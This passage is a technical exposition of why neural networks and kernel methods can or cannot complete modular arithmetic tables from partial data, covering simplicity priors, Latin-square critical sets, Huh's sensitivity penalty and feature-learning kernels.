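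Lattimore and Hutter concede that the choice of computer can have a fairly large effect on small problems, but expect the effect to disappear above about 1,000 inputs if the computer is natural. A table modulo 97 is well above that size. However, the training cells don't determine which computers count as natural, so that requires a separate assumption.

#### Can past experience justify a prior?

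Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple rules doesn't help choose between completions, because the same count applies to experience. Suppose someone has solved a hundred 3×3 puzzles and the answer was addition every time. One can number the 19,683 tables and treat the series of puzzles as a single function from puzzle number to table number, with puzzle 101 as an unseen input. If every series is a candidate, each of the 19,683 tables comes next in equally many of them.

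They make the same point with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, and it survives a day only if it gives the right answer to that day's input. After three days, every survivor has answered all three inputs correctly. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in nineteen gets through the fourth day. Selection removes creatures that have already failed, and it improves later survival only if some functions were more common than others in the original population.

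Ebtekar and colleagues ask Goldblum and colleagues "low complexity relative to what, and why", though they do not deny that real data are simple. They answer that a learner should prefer what is accessible, meaning whatever a short program can produce using all the information the learner already has. They prove that if Solomonoff induction has access to that information, another predictor can beat it by at most the amount of information about the data that the predictor's code already contains and the learner lacks, up to a constant. They also prove that no short program can be expected to create much information of that kind.

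This guarantee improves on a bare appeal to simplicity because it explains why a learner need not worry about most of the 10⁹³⁴⁸ completions. Nobody could pick out a particular scrambled table in advance without already knowing its contents. But the guarantee does not make the accessible answer true, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. It also applies only to log loss, which penalises a predictor according to the probability it gave to the right answer, and does not extend to the number of wrong cells. And it applies to predictions made one after another, with the right answer revealed each time, whereas a network has to fill in all the held-out cells of an operation table without feedback.

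Experimenters do not choose operation tables at random. All twelve of the operations that Power and colleagues used have short descriptions, so a uniform prior would be a poor guide to the tables in papers on grokking. But a network that starts with random weights and trains on 4,704 cells has no access to this fact about experimenters. If it favours tables with short descriptions, the preference must come from its own inductive bias.

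### What "statistically equal" means

Every completion gives the training cells the same likelihood, so the training cells alone can never change the odds between two completions. If a learner assigns two completions equal probability at the start, they will still be equally probable after it has seen the training cells.

Completions that fit the training cells equally well are equally probable only if the prior over them is uniform. They can differ in how long they take to describe and in how easily a network can represent them. The equal fit also applies to tables, not to networks. Two networks that answer every training cell correctly can have different training losses because they differ in confidence, even if they have learned the same table.

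The completions no longer all fit equally well once the experimenter reveals another cell, because each new cell rules out 96 of every 97 that remain. AlquBoj and colleagues were therefore right to call the hypotheses plausible only "initially".

The equality also holds for datasets that are not algorithmic, such as images of handwritten digits. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. That number is finite, so the proof applies unchanged. For any image outside the training set, as many of the functions that fit the training data label it a 3 as label it a 7. With digits, however, people readily prefer functions that give similar images the same label, because two images that differ in a few pixels usually show the same numeral.

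## Which assumptions settle the missing cells

Someone filling in an operation table needs a different reason to prefer one completion. A simple way to find one is to rule out every table that breaks some condition, such as the no-repeats condition that settled the letter puzzle. With five symbols, and before the learner has seen any cells, stricter conditions leave the following numbers of tables.

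| Tables allowed | Number with five symbols |
|---|---|
| Any table | 298,023,223,876,953,125 |
| Latin squares | 161,280 |
| Addition modulo 5, with rows, columns and answers renamed separately | 17,280 |
| Addition modulo 5, with one renaming shared by all three | 30 |

There are 120 ways to rename the rows, 120 for the columns and 120 for the answers, which makes 1,728,000 combinations. Many of them give the same table. For example, adding 1 to every row label and 1 to every answer leaves the addition table unchanged. Each table arises from exactly 100 combinations, which gives the 17,280 tables. If the rows, columns and answers share one renaming, there are 120 choices, and each table arises from four of them.

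Subtraction is among the 17,280 tables but not among the 30. Since a − b is a + (−b), relabelling each column b as −b turns the addition table into the subtraction table. No shared renaming can do this, because addition gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a) and subtraction does not.

From here on, "renamed" means with separate renamings unless stated otherwise. When the number of symbols is prime, as with 5, 7 and 97, every group table is a renamed addition table. About one in nine Latin squares with five symbols is a renamed addition table, but the share falls quickly with more symbols. He and Kim (2019), in *Learning Algebraic Structures*, list 61,479,419,904,000 Latin squares with seven symbols, of which only one in 141,184 is a renamed addition table. They also point out that a Latin square need not be associative.

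### What associativity adds

An operation is associative if (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z) for all x, y and z. In the letter puzzle, A ∘ B is blank, but the printed cells include C ∘ E = A, E ∘ B = D and C ∘ D = C. If the operation is associative, then

A ∘ B = (C ∘ E) ∘ B = C ∘ (E ∘ B) = C ∘ D = C

Two of these three cells lie outside the blank's row and column. The no-repeats condition, by contrast, excludes a letter only when it already appears in that row or column.

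Associativity is enough to complete the puzzle. Combining A with itself repeatedly gives A, then E, then an unknown letter, then C (because E ∘ E = C), then D (because A ∘ C = D), and then A again. Such a sequence, if it returns to its start after five steps, either repeats one letter or runs through five different letters. This one already contains different letters, so the unknown letter is B. Every letter is now a known number of A's combined, and adding the numbers for any two letters gives the cell for that pair.

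Other partly filled tables have many associative completions. *A Neural Network for Semigroups* (Balzin and Shminke, 2021) reports 183,732 associative tables on five symbols, which is more than the number of Latin squares of that size. In one of its examples, sixteen cells contain a 1 and the other nine are blank. Any combination of 1s and 2s in the blanks makes the table associative, because every product of three symbols then equals 1, so there are at least 512 completions.

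Balzin and Shminke trained a network to complete associative tables with half of their cells missing. Its answer was associative in 82% of the test cases but matched the original table in only about 15%. Associativity and the Latin square condition, that no symbol repeats in a row or column, are far more restrictive together than separately. A table that meets both is a group table, and there are only 30 of these on five symbols.

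### A bound for a finite set of tables

Suppose the true table belongs to a finite set H of allowed tables, and the training cells are m independent, uniform draws. A table that is wrong in more than a share ε of its cells agrees with one draw with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with all m draws with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The set contains at most |H| such tables, so the chance that any of them fits all the training cells is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

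error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every table in H that fits the training cells has an error no larger than this bound. The bound also holds for a random split. Anselm Blumer and colleagues published bounds of this kind in 1987 under the name Occam's razor. Huh (2026), in *Open Problem*, places these bounds in an early tradition that judged learning by whether it recovered exact, minimal rules.

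The next table applies the bound modulo 97, with 4,704 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Tables allowed | Natural logarithm of their number | Bound on the whole table | Bound on the held-out cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any table | 43,043 | 9.2 | none |
| Latin squares | at least 24,800 | at least 5.3 | none |
| Addition, separate renamings | 1,036 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Addition, one shared renaming | 345 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

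An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 9.2 gives no information. Assuming the table is a Latin square does not help enough. The figure for Latin squares comes from a lower bound on their number, (n!)^(2n) / n^(n²), which *On the size of the minimum critical set of a Latin square* (Ghandehari, Hatami and Mahmoodian, 2005) uses in a counting proof.

For renamed addition tables, the bound allows up to 2,078 wrong cells, or 44% of the held-out cells. That error rate would be much better than guessing, but far worse than the perfect scores that networks achieve.

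### How few cells can fix an addition table

The bound applies to a typical random choice of cells. A helpful teacher could choose the cells instead, and mathematicians have long asked how few the teacher would need. A critical set of a Latin square is a set of filled cells that fits only that square, and would fit others if any cell were removed. Hatami and Qian (2016), in *Teaching dimension, VC dimension and critical sets for Latin squares*, point out that the size of the smallest critical set corresponds to what learning theorists call the minimum teaching dimension.

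For addition modulo 5, six cells are enough.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| **1** | 1 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| **2** | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| **3** | ? | ? | ? | ? | 2 |
| **4** | ? | ? | ? | 2 | 3 |

The top right cell must be 4, because its row already contains 0 and 1 and its column contains 2 and 3. The cell to its left must then be 3, and the next one 2. Working down the table from right to left in each row fills in the rest.

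Six is also the minimum. Bean (2026), in *A counting proof for the smallest critical set in a Latin square*, proved that if fewer than n²/4 (rounded down) cells of an n-symbol table are filled, the number of Latin squares that fit is even, so the solution is never unique. For example, five cells along the diagonal of the addition table modulo 5 leave 48 Latin squares. Bean developed the proof with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. It settles a conjecture from 1979. The best earlier result for large n, by Hatami and Qian, was that at least n²/10,000 cells are needed.

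The minimum modulo 97 is 2,352 cells, a quarter of the table, and the addition table needs only that many. Many other Latin squares need far more. Ghandehari and colleagues proved that, for large n, some squares have no critical set smaller than about n² − 2.7n^(5/3), nearly the whole table. The random Latin squares on which Gu and colleagues' networks failed may have been similar, with training cells that did not determine the rest even for a solver who knew the no-repeats condition.

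A solver who knows that the table is a renamed addition table modulo 97 needs at most 289 well-chosen cells to fill in the rest. Suppose two complete rows are visible. Under the renaming, going from each symbol in one row to the symbol below it in the other amounts to adding a fixed number. Because 97 is prime, repeating this step visits all 97 symbols. Any other row comes from applying the step to the first row some number of times, and one cell of that row shows how many. Two rows and one column, 289 cells in total, therefore settle the table.

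Two different renamed addition tables modulo 97 therefore differ in at least 192 cells. If a row or column differs between the tables, it differs in at least two cells, because it contains every symbol once. With fewer than 192 differences, at least two rows and two columns would match completely, which would make the tables identical. So a learner that can only produce these tables gets either every cell right or at least 2% of them wrong.

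### Why low rank does not pick out groups

A trained network has no list of allowed tables, so training will produce a group table only if that table scores lower than the alternatives on some measure that training can reduce gradually. In matrix completion, a related problem, that measure is rank, the smallest number of rows that can be combined to give all the others. Film ratings are a typical example, because a few tastes account for most people's scores. If a rank-one matrix has 2 and 4 in its top row and 3 below the 2, the remaining entry must be 6.

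Weight decay can produce a preference for low rank. If a learner represents a matrix M as a product AB and keeps the squared weights small, the smallest total it can reach is

min (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = 2 × (sum of the singular values of M)

where ‖A‖² is the sum of A's squared entries. The singular values measure how strongly M stretches space in different directions, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. Huh notes that their sum is an inexact but usable stand-in for rank.

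An operation table contains symbols, which must be converted to numbers before its rank can be computed. One encoding that assumes no order among the symbols uses a separate matrix for each answer, with a 1 wherever that answer appears and a 0 elsewhere. For an n × n Latin square, each of these matrices has exactly one 1 in every row and column, so its rows are linearly independent. Its rank is therefore n, the highest possible, and every singular value is 1.

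This is true of all Latin squares, so minimising rank or the sum of singular values cannot favour addition over a scrambled Latin square. A table with the same letter in every cell scores much lower on both measures, with a rank of one. A preference for low rank can therefore pull a learner away from the group table. Huh adds that standard matrix-completion theory, applied to a group table, would require more cells than the table has.

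### Symbols as matrices

Huh (2025), in *Discovering Group Structures via Unitary Representation Learning*, proposed a model with a different preference. It gives every symbol three n × n matrices of adjustable weights: A_a for a symbol that labels a row, B_b for one that labels a column and C_c for one that is an answer. The score for the statement a ∘ b = c is

T(a, b, c) = Tr(A_a B_b C_c) / n

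where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Training pushes the score towards 1 for correct statements and towards 0 for incorrect ones.

For addition modulo 5, one solution uses matrices that shift a list of five items. A₃ moves every item three places round, B₄ moves them four places, and C_c moves them back by c places. If c = 2, the three shifts return every item to its starting place, so the product is the identity matrix, whose trace is 5, and the score is 1. For any other c, every item ends up somewhere else, so the product has only zeros on its diagonal and the score is 0. The same construction works for every finite group if each shift is replaced by the rearrangement that a group element produces when it multiplies every element of the group.

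Matrix multiplication is associative, which makes the model well suited to groups but does not prevent it from learning other tables. The model can represent every possible table exactly (Huh, Horesh and Jeong, 2025, *Functional Compression as Occam's Razor*), so any preference for groups must come from how it is trained.

Huh adds a penalty for sensitivity, meaning how much the scores change when the weights change slightly. It adds up the squared rate of change of every score with respect to every weight, which comes to

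H = Σ ‖A_a B_b‖² + Σ ‖B_b C_c‖² + Σ ‖C_c A_a‖²

Each sum runs over all pairs of symbols, and here ‖X‖² is the sum of X's squared entries divided by n. The penalty doesn't depend on the held-out answers, so training can use it when most of the table is missing.

### The floor of 3n²

In a Latin square, every pair of a row and a column, a column and an answer, or an answer and a row occurs in exactly one cell. The penalty therefore splits into one group of three terms for each cell. Huh and colleagues prove that if the model gives the correct statement for a cell a score of 1, then

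‖A_a B_b‖² + ‖B_b C_c‖² + ‖C_c A_a‖² ≥ 3

This is easy to check if we replace the matrices with ordinary numbers x, y and z, where xyz = 1. The three squares multiply to (xyz)⁴ = 1, and three positive numbers whose product is 1 add up to at least 3. The proof for matrices takes more work because the order of multiplication matters.

The penalty for exactly fitting a table with n² cells is at least 3n², or 28,227 for a table modulo 97. Huh and colleagues prove that a Latin square can reach this lower bound if and only if it is a renamed group table. They also confirm Huh's 2025 conjecture that the standard matrices of a group give the lowest penalty for its table. They checked the main theorems in the proof-checking language Lean.

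The shift matrices show why group tables reach the floor. Shifts are unitary, which means they preserve lengths, and a product of unitary matrices is also unitary. Each term is therefore exactly 1, and each cell contributes 3.

In the other direction, a cell contributes exactly 3 only if its three matrices are unitary and multiply to the identity. A_a B_b must then be the inverse of C_c, so it depends only on the answer. After a suitable renaming and change of coordinates, the three roles can share a single matrix ρ(a) for each symbol, with ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(a ∘ b). Then

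ρ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) = ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c) = ρ(a ∘ (b ∘ c))

Different symbols must have different matrices, or the model could not give them different scores. The renamed table is therefore associative, and an associative Latin square is a group table. For any other Latin square, the lowest penalty exceeds 3n².

Huh and colleagues also fitted the model to tables of five to eight symbols with no cells missing. Tables that broke associativity more often tended to have higher penalties, although the theorem only distinguishes tables with no violations from tables with at least one.

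Some tables with repeats also reach the floor. In the table for a² + b² modulo 97, the rows for a and −a are identical, so they can share a matrix, and the remaining structure is addition. A table cannot reach the floor if two of its rows, or two of its columns, agree in some entries but differ in others. This excludes the minimum operation on {0, 1}, although it is associative. Low sensitivity is therefore not equivalent to associativity once repeats are allowed.

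The floor is related to description length, the measure of simplicity behind Solomonoff induction. Huh and colleagues point out that renamed group tables take on the order of n log n bits to describe, while almost all Latin squares take on the order of n² log n. Modulo 97, specifying one renamed addition table takes about 1,500 bits, while specifying one Latin square takes at least 35,800. The penalty favours tables with short descriptions, although it doesn't measure description length.

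### What happened in the experiments

Huh trained the model on 60% of the table for S₃, the group of permutations of three objects. Without a penalty, it fitted the training cells and failed on the rest. With the sensitivity penalty, it also fitted the training cells first, but around step 200 its matrices became unitary and its test accuracy rose to 100%. With ordinary weight decay, the matrices lost rank. The model still chose the right answers for S₃, although its scores were not exact. On addition modulo 6, weight decay gave only about 60% test accuracy.

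Huh then used the twelve operations from Power and colleagues' paper. The model filled in the addition table modulo 97 perfectly after training on about 18% of it, and did equally well on S₅, subtraction, division and a² + b². A version that used one set of matrices for all three roles needed only about 5% for addition and S₅.

The model was relying on more than the absence of repeats. Eighteen per cent of the table modulo 97 is about 1,694 cells, and five per cent is about 470. Both are well short of the 2,352 in Bean's theorem, so in each case at least one other Latin square must fit the same training cells.

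A shortage of weights does not explain the result either. For arithmetic modulo 97, three n × n × n blocks contain about 2.7 million weights, nearly seven times the number of non-embedding weights in Power and colleagues' transformer.

Huh reports that the model usually reached perfect test accuracy in about a hundredth of the training steps the transformer needed, and that sharing the matrices made it another ten times faster. The steps are not directly comparable, because Huh's model used all its training cells at every step and the transformer used a batch, but batch size is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

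Two standard ways of factorising three-way tables did much worse, which suggests that the matrix products matter. Tucker decomposition, which links its factors through another three-way table of weights, fitted the training cells but failed on the others. CP decomposition did reasonably well only on modular addition. It is equivalent to Huh's model with diagonal matrices, which give the same product in either order and so cannot represent a group like S₅, where order matters.

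### Incomplete tables and other operations

The theorem about the floor assumes that the learner sees the whole table. It doesn't show that a group table will have the lowest penalty when some cells are missing, or that gradient descent will find that minimum.

The penalty also does not distinguish between two renamed group tables that both fit the training cells, since both have the same floor. This happens whenever two rows contain no training cells, because swapping them gives another renamed group table that fits. It takes about n log n random draws, or 444 for 97 symbols, before every row is likely to contain a training cell.

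In May 2026, Huh posed the corresponding guarantee as an open problem, which is to prove that, with about n log n random cells, the completion that minimises the combined training loss and penalty is the full group table with high probability. The 5% result is close to that number of cells, but it comes from a version with shared matrices, in which a symbol with a blank row can still appear as a column label or an answer. It is encouraging evidence for a few operations, but it does not establish how the number of cells needed grows with n.

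A bias toward groups also makes other operations harder to learn. Huh's model needed much more data for a ∘ b = aba in S₅, for higher-degree polynomials, and for an operation that divides a by b when b is odd and subtracts b from a when b is even. Sharing the matrices strengthened this bias and worsened the results on the polynomials.

Across the twelve operations, Huh found that the model generalised worse on operations whose full tables had a higher minimum penalty. For this model, the minimum penalty is therefore a better guide to difficulty than formula length. Power and colleagues' transformer also needed more data for more complex operations, but it did better on operations where the order of a and b makes no difference, so its biases differed from those of Huh's model.

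## Why nearness between inputs does not give the answer

Huh's penalty is specialised because it favours groups. Most learning methods have a more general preference for giving similar inputs similar answers. AlquBoj and colleagues claim that this preference does not help with an operation table, because filling in the blanks is not interpolation.

The simplest way to interpolate is the nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the most similar training input and copies its answer. It fits the training data exactly, because every training cell is its own nearest neighbour, so it has to be judged on whether it can fill in the blank cells.

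Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, point out that when answers vary smoothly with the inputs, any general-purpose method should succeed with enough data, even one that just copies the answers of nearby inputs. They know of no comparably simple principle for modular arithmetic.

### Neighbours with the wrong answer

Here is the addition table modulo 5 with 2 + 4 blank and only the cells in its row and column shown.

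| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | | | | | 4 |
| **1** | | | | | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | | | | | 2 |
| **4** | | | | | 3 |

Under one-hot encoding, two different cells are √2 apart if they share a symbol in the same position and 2 apart if they don't. The eight cells shown are therefore the blank's nearest neighbours, and the other sixteen are all equally far from it.

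The missing answer is 1. None of the eight neighbours can contain a 1, because each symbol appears only once in row 2 and once in column 4, and the blank cell is where the 1 belongs in both. The other four 1s are all in distant cells. A nearest-neighbour rule therefore does worse than random guessing on a Latin square, since it gets every held-out cell wrong as long as the cell's row or column contains at least one training cell.

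A solver could instead choose an answer that none of the neighbours has. This works when every other cell in the row is visible. But when half of the table modulo 97 is used for training, each wrong answer has about a one-in-four chance of being absent from the training cells in both the row and the column. That leaves about 24 wrong answers and the right one, so a random guess among them is correct about 4% of the time.

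### Similarity that ignores names

Copying the nearest cell is crude, and a more careful method might weigh the evidence from all of them. A kernel method does this. Mohamadi and colleagues define it as a learner that chooses a similarity function K before seeing the data and then scores each answer by a weighted sum,

f(x) = λ₁K(x, x₁) + … + λₙK(x, xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs. The weights λ may depend on the training answers, but K may not.

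A learner is permutation-equivariant if renaming the symbols changes nothing except the names in its predictions. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that kernel regression, the standard way of choosing the weights, treats renamed inputs alike exactly when K itself does. Such a K cannot depend on whether a symbol is 3 or 4. It can depend only on which symbols two cells have in common, so it has at most four values:

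- α if both symbols match
- β if only the first symbols match, so the cells share a row
- β′ if only the second symbols match, so the cells share a column
- γ if neither matches

The quadratic kernel, for example, squares the number of matching symbols, so α = 4, β = β′ = 1 and γ = 0.

A pattern is any assignment of numbers to the p² cells. Such a kernel turns one pattern into another by replacing each number with a sum over the whole table, weighted by similarity. Some patterns come out unchanged except for a multiplier, called an eigenvalue. The larger the eigenvalue, the more readily the method produces the pattern. These patterns fall into four families, called eigenspaces. We write δ for α − β − β′ + γ.

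| Pattern | Dimension | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Same number in every cell | 1 | α + (p − 1)(β + β′) + (p − 1)²γ |
| Depends only on the row, averages zero | p − 1 | δ + p(β − γ) |
| Depends only on the column, averages zero | p − 1 | δ + p(β′ − γ) |
| Every row and every column adds up to zero | (p − 1)² | δ |

For the last family, suppose a cell contains the number v. The rest of its row adds up to −v, and so does the rest of its column. The cells outside that row and column add up to v, because the whole table adds up to zero. The weighted sum is therefore αv − βv − β′v + γv = δv. The other eigenvalues follow in the same way. The dimensions add up to p², so every pattern is a sum of one pattern from each family.

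The pattern for any one answer in the addition table has 1 in the cells that contain that answer and 0 everywhere else. Each row and column contains exactly one 1, so subtracting the average, 1/p, from every cell makes each row and column add up to zero. Apart from a constant, the pattern therefore lies entirely in the largest eigenspace.

Modulo 97, this eigenspace has 9,216 of the 9,409 dimensions. The quadratic kernel gives it an eigenvalue of 2, compared with 99 for row and column patterns and 196 for constants. The kernel is thus most strongly biased against the kind of pattern that addition needs. Scrambled Latin squares also lie in this eigenspace, and the kernel treats everything in it alike, so it does not favour addition over any of them.

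### How much of the table a kernel needs

A kernel method trained on n cells builds its scores for each answer from n patterns, one per cell. Because K was fixed in advance and does not depend on names, these patterns are no better suited to addition than to a renamed version of it. Averaged over all renamings, a single direction in the largest eigenspace captures 1/(p − 1)² of the part of the target that varies, so n directions together capture at most n/(p − 1)² of it. For 4,704 cells modulo 97, that is 51%.

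Mohamadi and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers kernels that share information between answers. The expected squared error, added up over the whole table, is at least

p² (1 − 1/p − (n/p²) e^(2/(p−1)))

A predictor that scores every answer 0 has an error of p². Modulo 97, a kernel method trained on half of the table has at least 48% of that error on average. The share of the table that a kernel method needs doesn't shrink as p grows, but Mohamadi and colleagues show that it can shrink for networks that learn features.

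The bound also bears on networks early in training. While the weights have moved only a little, a network behaves approximately like a kernel method with

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at x. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that this kernel can fit the training data exactly if a two-layer network is wide enough. In their experiments, it changed little until the network had fitted its training cells, and a great deal afterwards. Their explanation of the delay in grokking is that a network first fits the table as a kernel method would, which cannot generalise well, and only later changes its features.

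A learner can be unaffected by how the answers are named and still avoid the failure. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that gradient descent from independent random weights is permutation-equivariant throughout training, and so is the widely used algorithm Adam, yet networks trained in these ways do fill in the table. The bound also needs a fixed kernel. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a lower bound for any learner that is unaffected by renaming the answers, with or without a kernel, but the argument relies on answers that never occur in the training data. It therefore does not typically apply to half of the table modulo 97, which contains each answer about 48 times.

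#### Squared error and accuracy

Mohamadi and colleagues stress that their bound applies to squared error, not accuracy. A learner that scores the right answer 0.02 and each wrong answer 0.01 in every cell is always right, yet its squared error is 97% of the error from scoring everything 0. They suspect that a similar limit holds for accuracy but do not prove it.

Suppose one cell of the addition table modulo 5 is missing and the quadratic kernel fits the other 24 exactly. For the missing cell, the kernel gives the right answer a score of −4/31 and each of the four wrong answers a score of 7/31, so the right answer ranks last.

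This is not peculiar to the quadratic kernel or to five symbols. When kernel regression fits all the other cells exactly, the right answer's score minus any wrong answer's score is

1 − p²/D

where D is the sum of δ/μ over the eigenvalues μ of p² independent patterns. For the largest eigenspace, each ratio is 1. If cells with a symbol in common count as more similar than cells with none, and no similarity is negative, all the other ratios are below 1. D is then less than p², and the difference is negative. Even with 9,408 of the 9,409 cells modulo 97, such a method ranks the right answer last. Its squared error over the whole table is tiny, because it has fitted every other cell.

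### The encoding decides what is near

All of this assumes that symbols carry no information beyond their identity. If the inputs are instead written as ordinary numbers, a learner can use the fact that 3 is closer to 4 than to 0.

AlquBoj and colleagues compared the two situations in a small two-layer network. In one version, the network received a and b as plain numbers, along with fixed codes for the operation and the equals sign. Its training and held-out accuracy rose together on addition, but it failed to generalise on multiplication. In the other version, the network learned an embedding for each number. It generalised on both operations, but only some time after fitting the training cells.

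They attribute the failure on multiplication to its answers not being linearly separable, meaning that straight boundaries cannot divide them. But the answers in the addition table aren't linearly separable either. Modulo 5, the totals 2 and 7 both give the answer 2, and none of the totals between them does.

A better explanation is how the answer changes from one cell to the next. In the addition table, one step along a row changes the answer by 1, apart from a single drop back to 0. A network can add its two inputs by giving them equal weights, and then it only has to learn an answer for each total from 0 to 192. Most totals occur in many cells, so a held-out cell usually has the same total as several training cells. In multiplication modulo 97, the row for 50 begins 0, 50, 3, 53, 6. Across the non-zero rows, one step changes the answer by 24.5 on average, if 0 is treated as following 96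 and the difference is measured the shorter way round.

#### Multiplication as renamed addition

Multiplication looks irregular only because its symbols are in an unhelpful order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the non-zero numbers:

3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5

and 3⁶ is 1 again. Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 7 amounts to adding exponents modulo 6. For example, 6 × 5 becomes 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves 2, and 3² = 2. Here is the multiplication table in the order of the powers.

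| × | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **6** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **5** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Each row is the one above it moved one place to the left, as in an addition table. A group is cyclic if all its elements are powers of a single element, called a generator. Under multiplication modulo 7, only 3 and 5 are generators. The powers of 2, for example, are just 1, 2 and 4. AlquBoj and colleagues mistakenly write that every element except the identity is a generator, and they call cyclic groups "simple", a word that means something else in group theory.

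A network given abstract symbols cannot distinguish addition from multiplication, as Power and colleagues noted, but a network given plain numbers can. Replacing each non-zero number with its exponent would turn multiplication into addition, so the second network should then learn multiplication as easily as addition.

#### A geometry supplied in advance

An experimenter can also build a helpful notion of nearness into a kernel method. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, did this for subtraction modulo 97. They described each cell (a, b) by waves across the table, using the cosine and sine of

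2π(ra + sb)/97

for whole numbers r and s between −M and M. Subtraction needs only the wave with r = 1 and s = −1. The learner could adjust the weight of each wave but not the waves themselves, so it was a kernel method whose similarity did depend on the names of the symbols.

It trained on 3,763 cells, about 40% of the table. With 1,089 waves (M = 16), it predicted every held-out cell correctly, without delay. With 4,225 waves (M = 32), its accuracy fell to 18.5%, and with the widest range Kam and colleagues tried, it was below 7%. The right wave was included every time, but the training cells no longer distinguished it well enough from the others.

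When M reaches its limit of 48, all 9,409 waves are present, and their contributions to the similarity between any two different cells cancel to exactly zero. The kernel then does not depend on how the numbers are named. The small set of waves worked for subtraction because it suits patterns that vary slowly around the cycle of numbers, as subtraction does. Multiplication needs waves of every frequency, so the same set cannot represent it.

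### Can a network learn its own geometry?

One could object that a trained network still interpolates. Training moves the embeddings, so cells that began equally far apart may end up close together if they have the same answer. Predicting a held-out cell would then be ordinary interpolation between neighbours in the new arrangement.

The objection that a network interpolates in some geometry is trivially true if any geometry is allowed. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that any learner counts as a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the data, since one can define K(x, x′) = Ψ(x)Ψ(x′) for a finished predictor Ψ. The objection is therefore informative only if someone can specify the geometry and show that it explains how the network generalises.

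Mallinar and colleagues did so with a Recursive Feature Machine, which adds feature learning to a kernel method. It measures similarity through a matrix M, which starts as the identity. In each round, the machine fits the training cells exactly and then calculates how strongly its scores respond to changes in each input coordinate. The new matrix is

M = (average of JᵀJ over the training cells)^(1/2)

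where J contains the rates of change of all the scores with respect to the inputs. Directions that affect the scores more count for more in the next round.

The first round is an ordinary kernel method. On tables of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61, accuracy on the held-out cells stayed near zero for several rounds and then jumped to 100%. The training error was zero in every round, so only the change of geometry could have caused the jump.

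The learned matrix has a visible structure. At the start, it contains no link between a symbol in first position and a symbol in second position. After learning addition, the link between first symbol i and second symbol j depends only on the difference i − j, wrapped around the modulus. A matrix of this kind is called circulant. Writing w for the strength of the link, the comparison between cells (a, b) and (a′, b′) includes the sum

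w(a − b′) + w(a′ − b)

The two differences are equal exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. The quadratic kernel squares the sum of two strengths w, and this square is larger on average when the two strengths are the same number than when they are unrelated. Cells with the same answer therefore tend to be more similar, even if the strengths are random.

Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix and gave them to a standard kernel method that learned no features. It generalised, and did better than the feature-learning machine, which had to find its own matrix. For multiplication, they first had to order the symbols by powers of 2 modulo 61. The feature-learning machine did not receive this ordering, and its matrix for multiplication seemed to have no pattern until they rearranged it in the same way.

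Neural networks learned similar matrices in their first layer. When trained on 17.5% of the table, networks given transformed inputs reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks given one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000. Mallinar and colleagues also connect these matrices to the circular representations other researchers have found in networks.

These results support the objection, and they show that a learner can both interpolate and discover. The final predictor interpolates, but in a geometry that contains most of the solution. An off-the-shelf method could do the rest when Mallinar and colleagues supplied that geometry; otherwise, the machine had to find it from the training cells. AlquBoj and colleagues are right that nearness between the original inputs does not help, and a successful learner discovers a better notion of nearness.

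Mallinar and colleagues disagree with Mohamadi and colleagues about when feature learning begins. In Mallinar's experiments, measures of structure improved gradually from early in training, in the machine and, for the most part, in neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues saw no significant evidence of a separate first phase without feature learning. This disagreement does not affect the lower bound for fixed kernels.

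A failure of fixed kernels does not show that a better geometry exists. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026), Pozdnyakov proves similar lower bounds for the Möbius function, which is 0 for whole numbers divisible by a square greater than 1 and otherwise depends on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. There are also similar ways to avoid these bounds, such as changing the encoding or using a learner that does not treat rotated inputs alike. These changes are easy to make, but Pozdnyakov expects the function to remain unlearnable.

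#### When the learned geometry is incomplete

A learner may also find only part of a useful geometry. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained Recursive Feature Machines on the addition table modulo 61 without its main diagonal, the cells of the form a + a. The machines had 3,660 of the 3,721 cells but got none of the diagonal right. When the researchers moved one randomly chosen cell from the training set to the test set, the machine with a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity falls off with distance, reached 98%. With a quadratic kernel, the researchers had to move about 200 cells to reach 91%.

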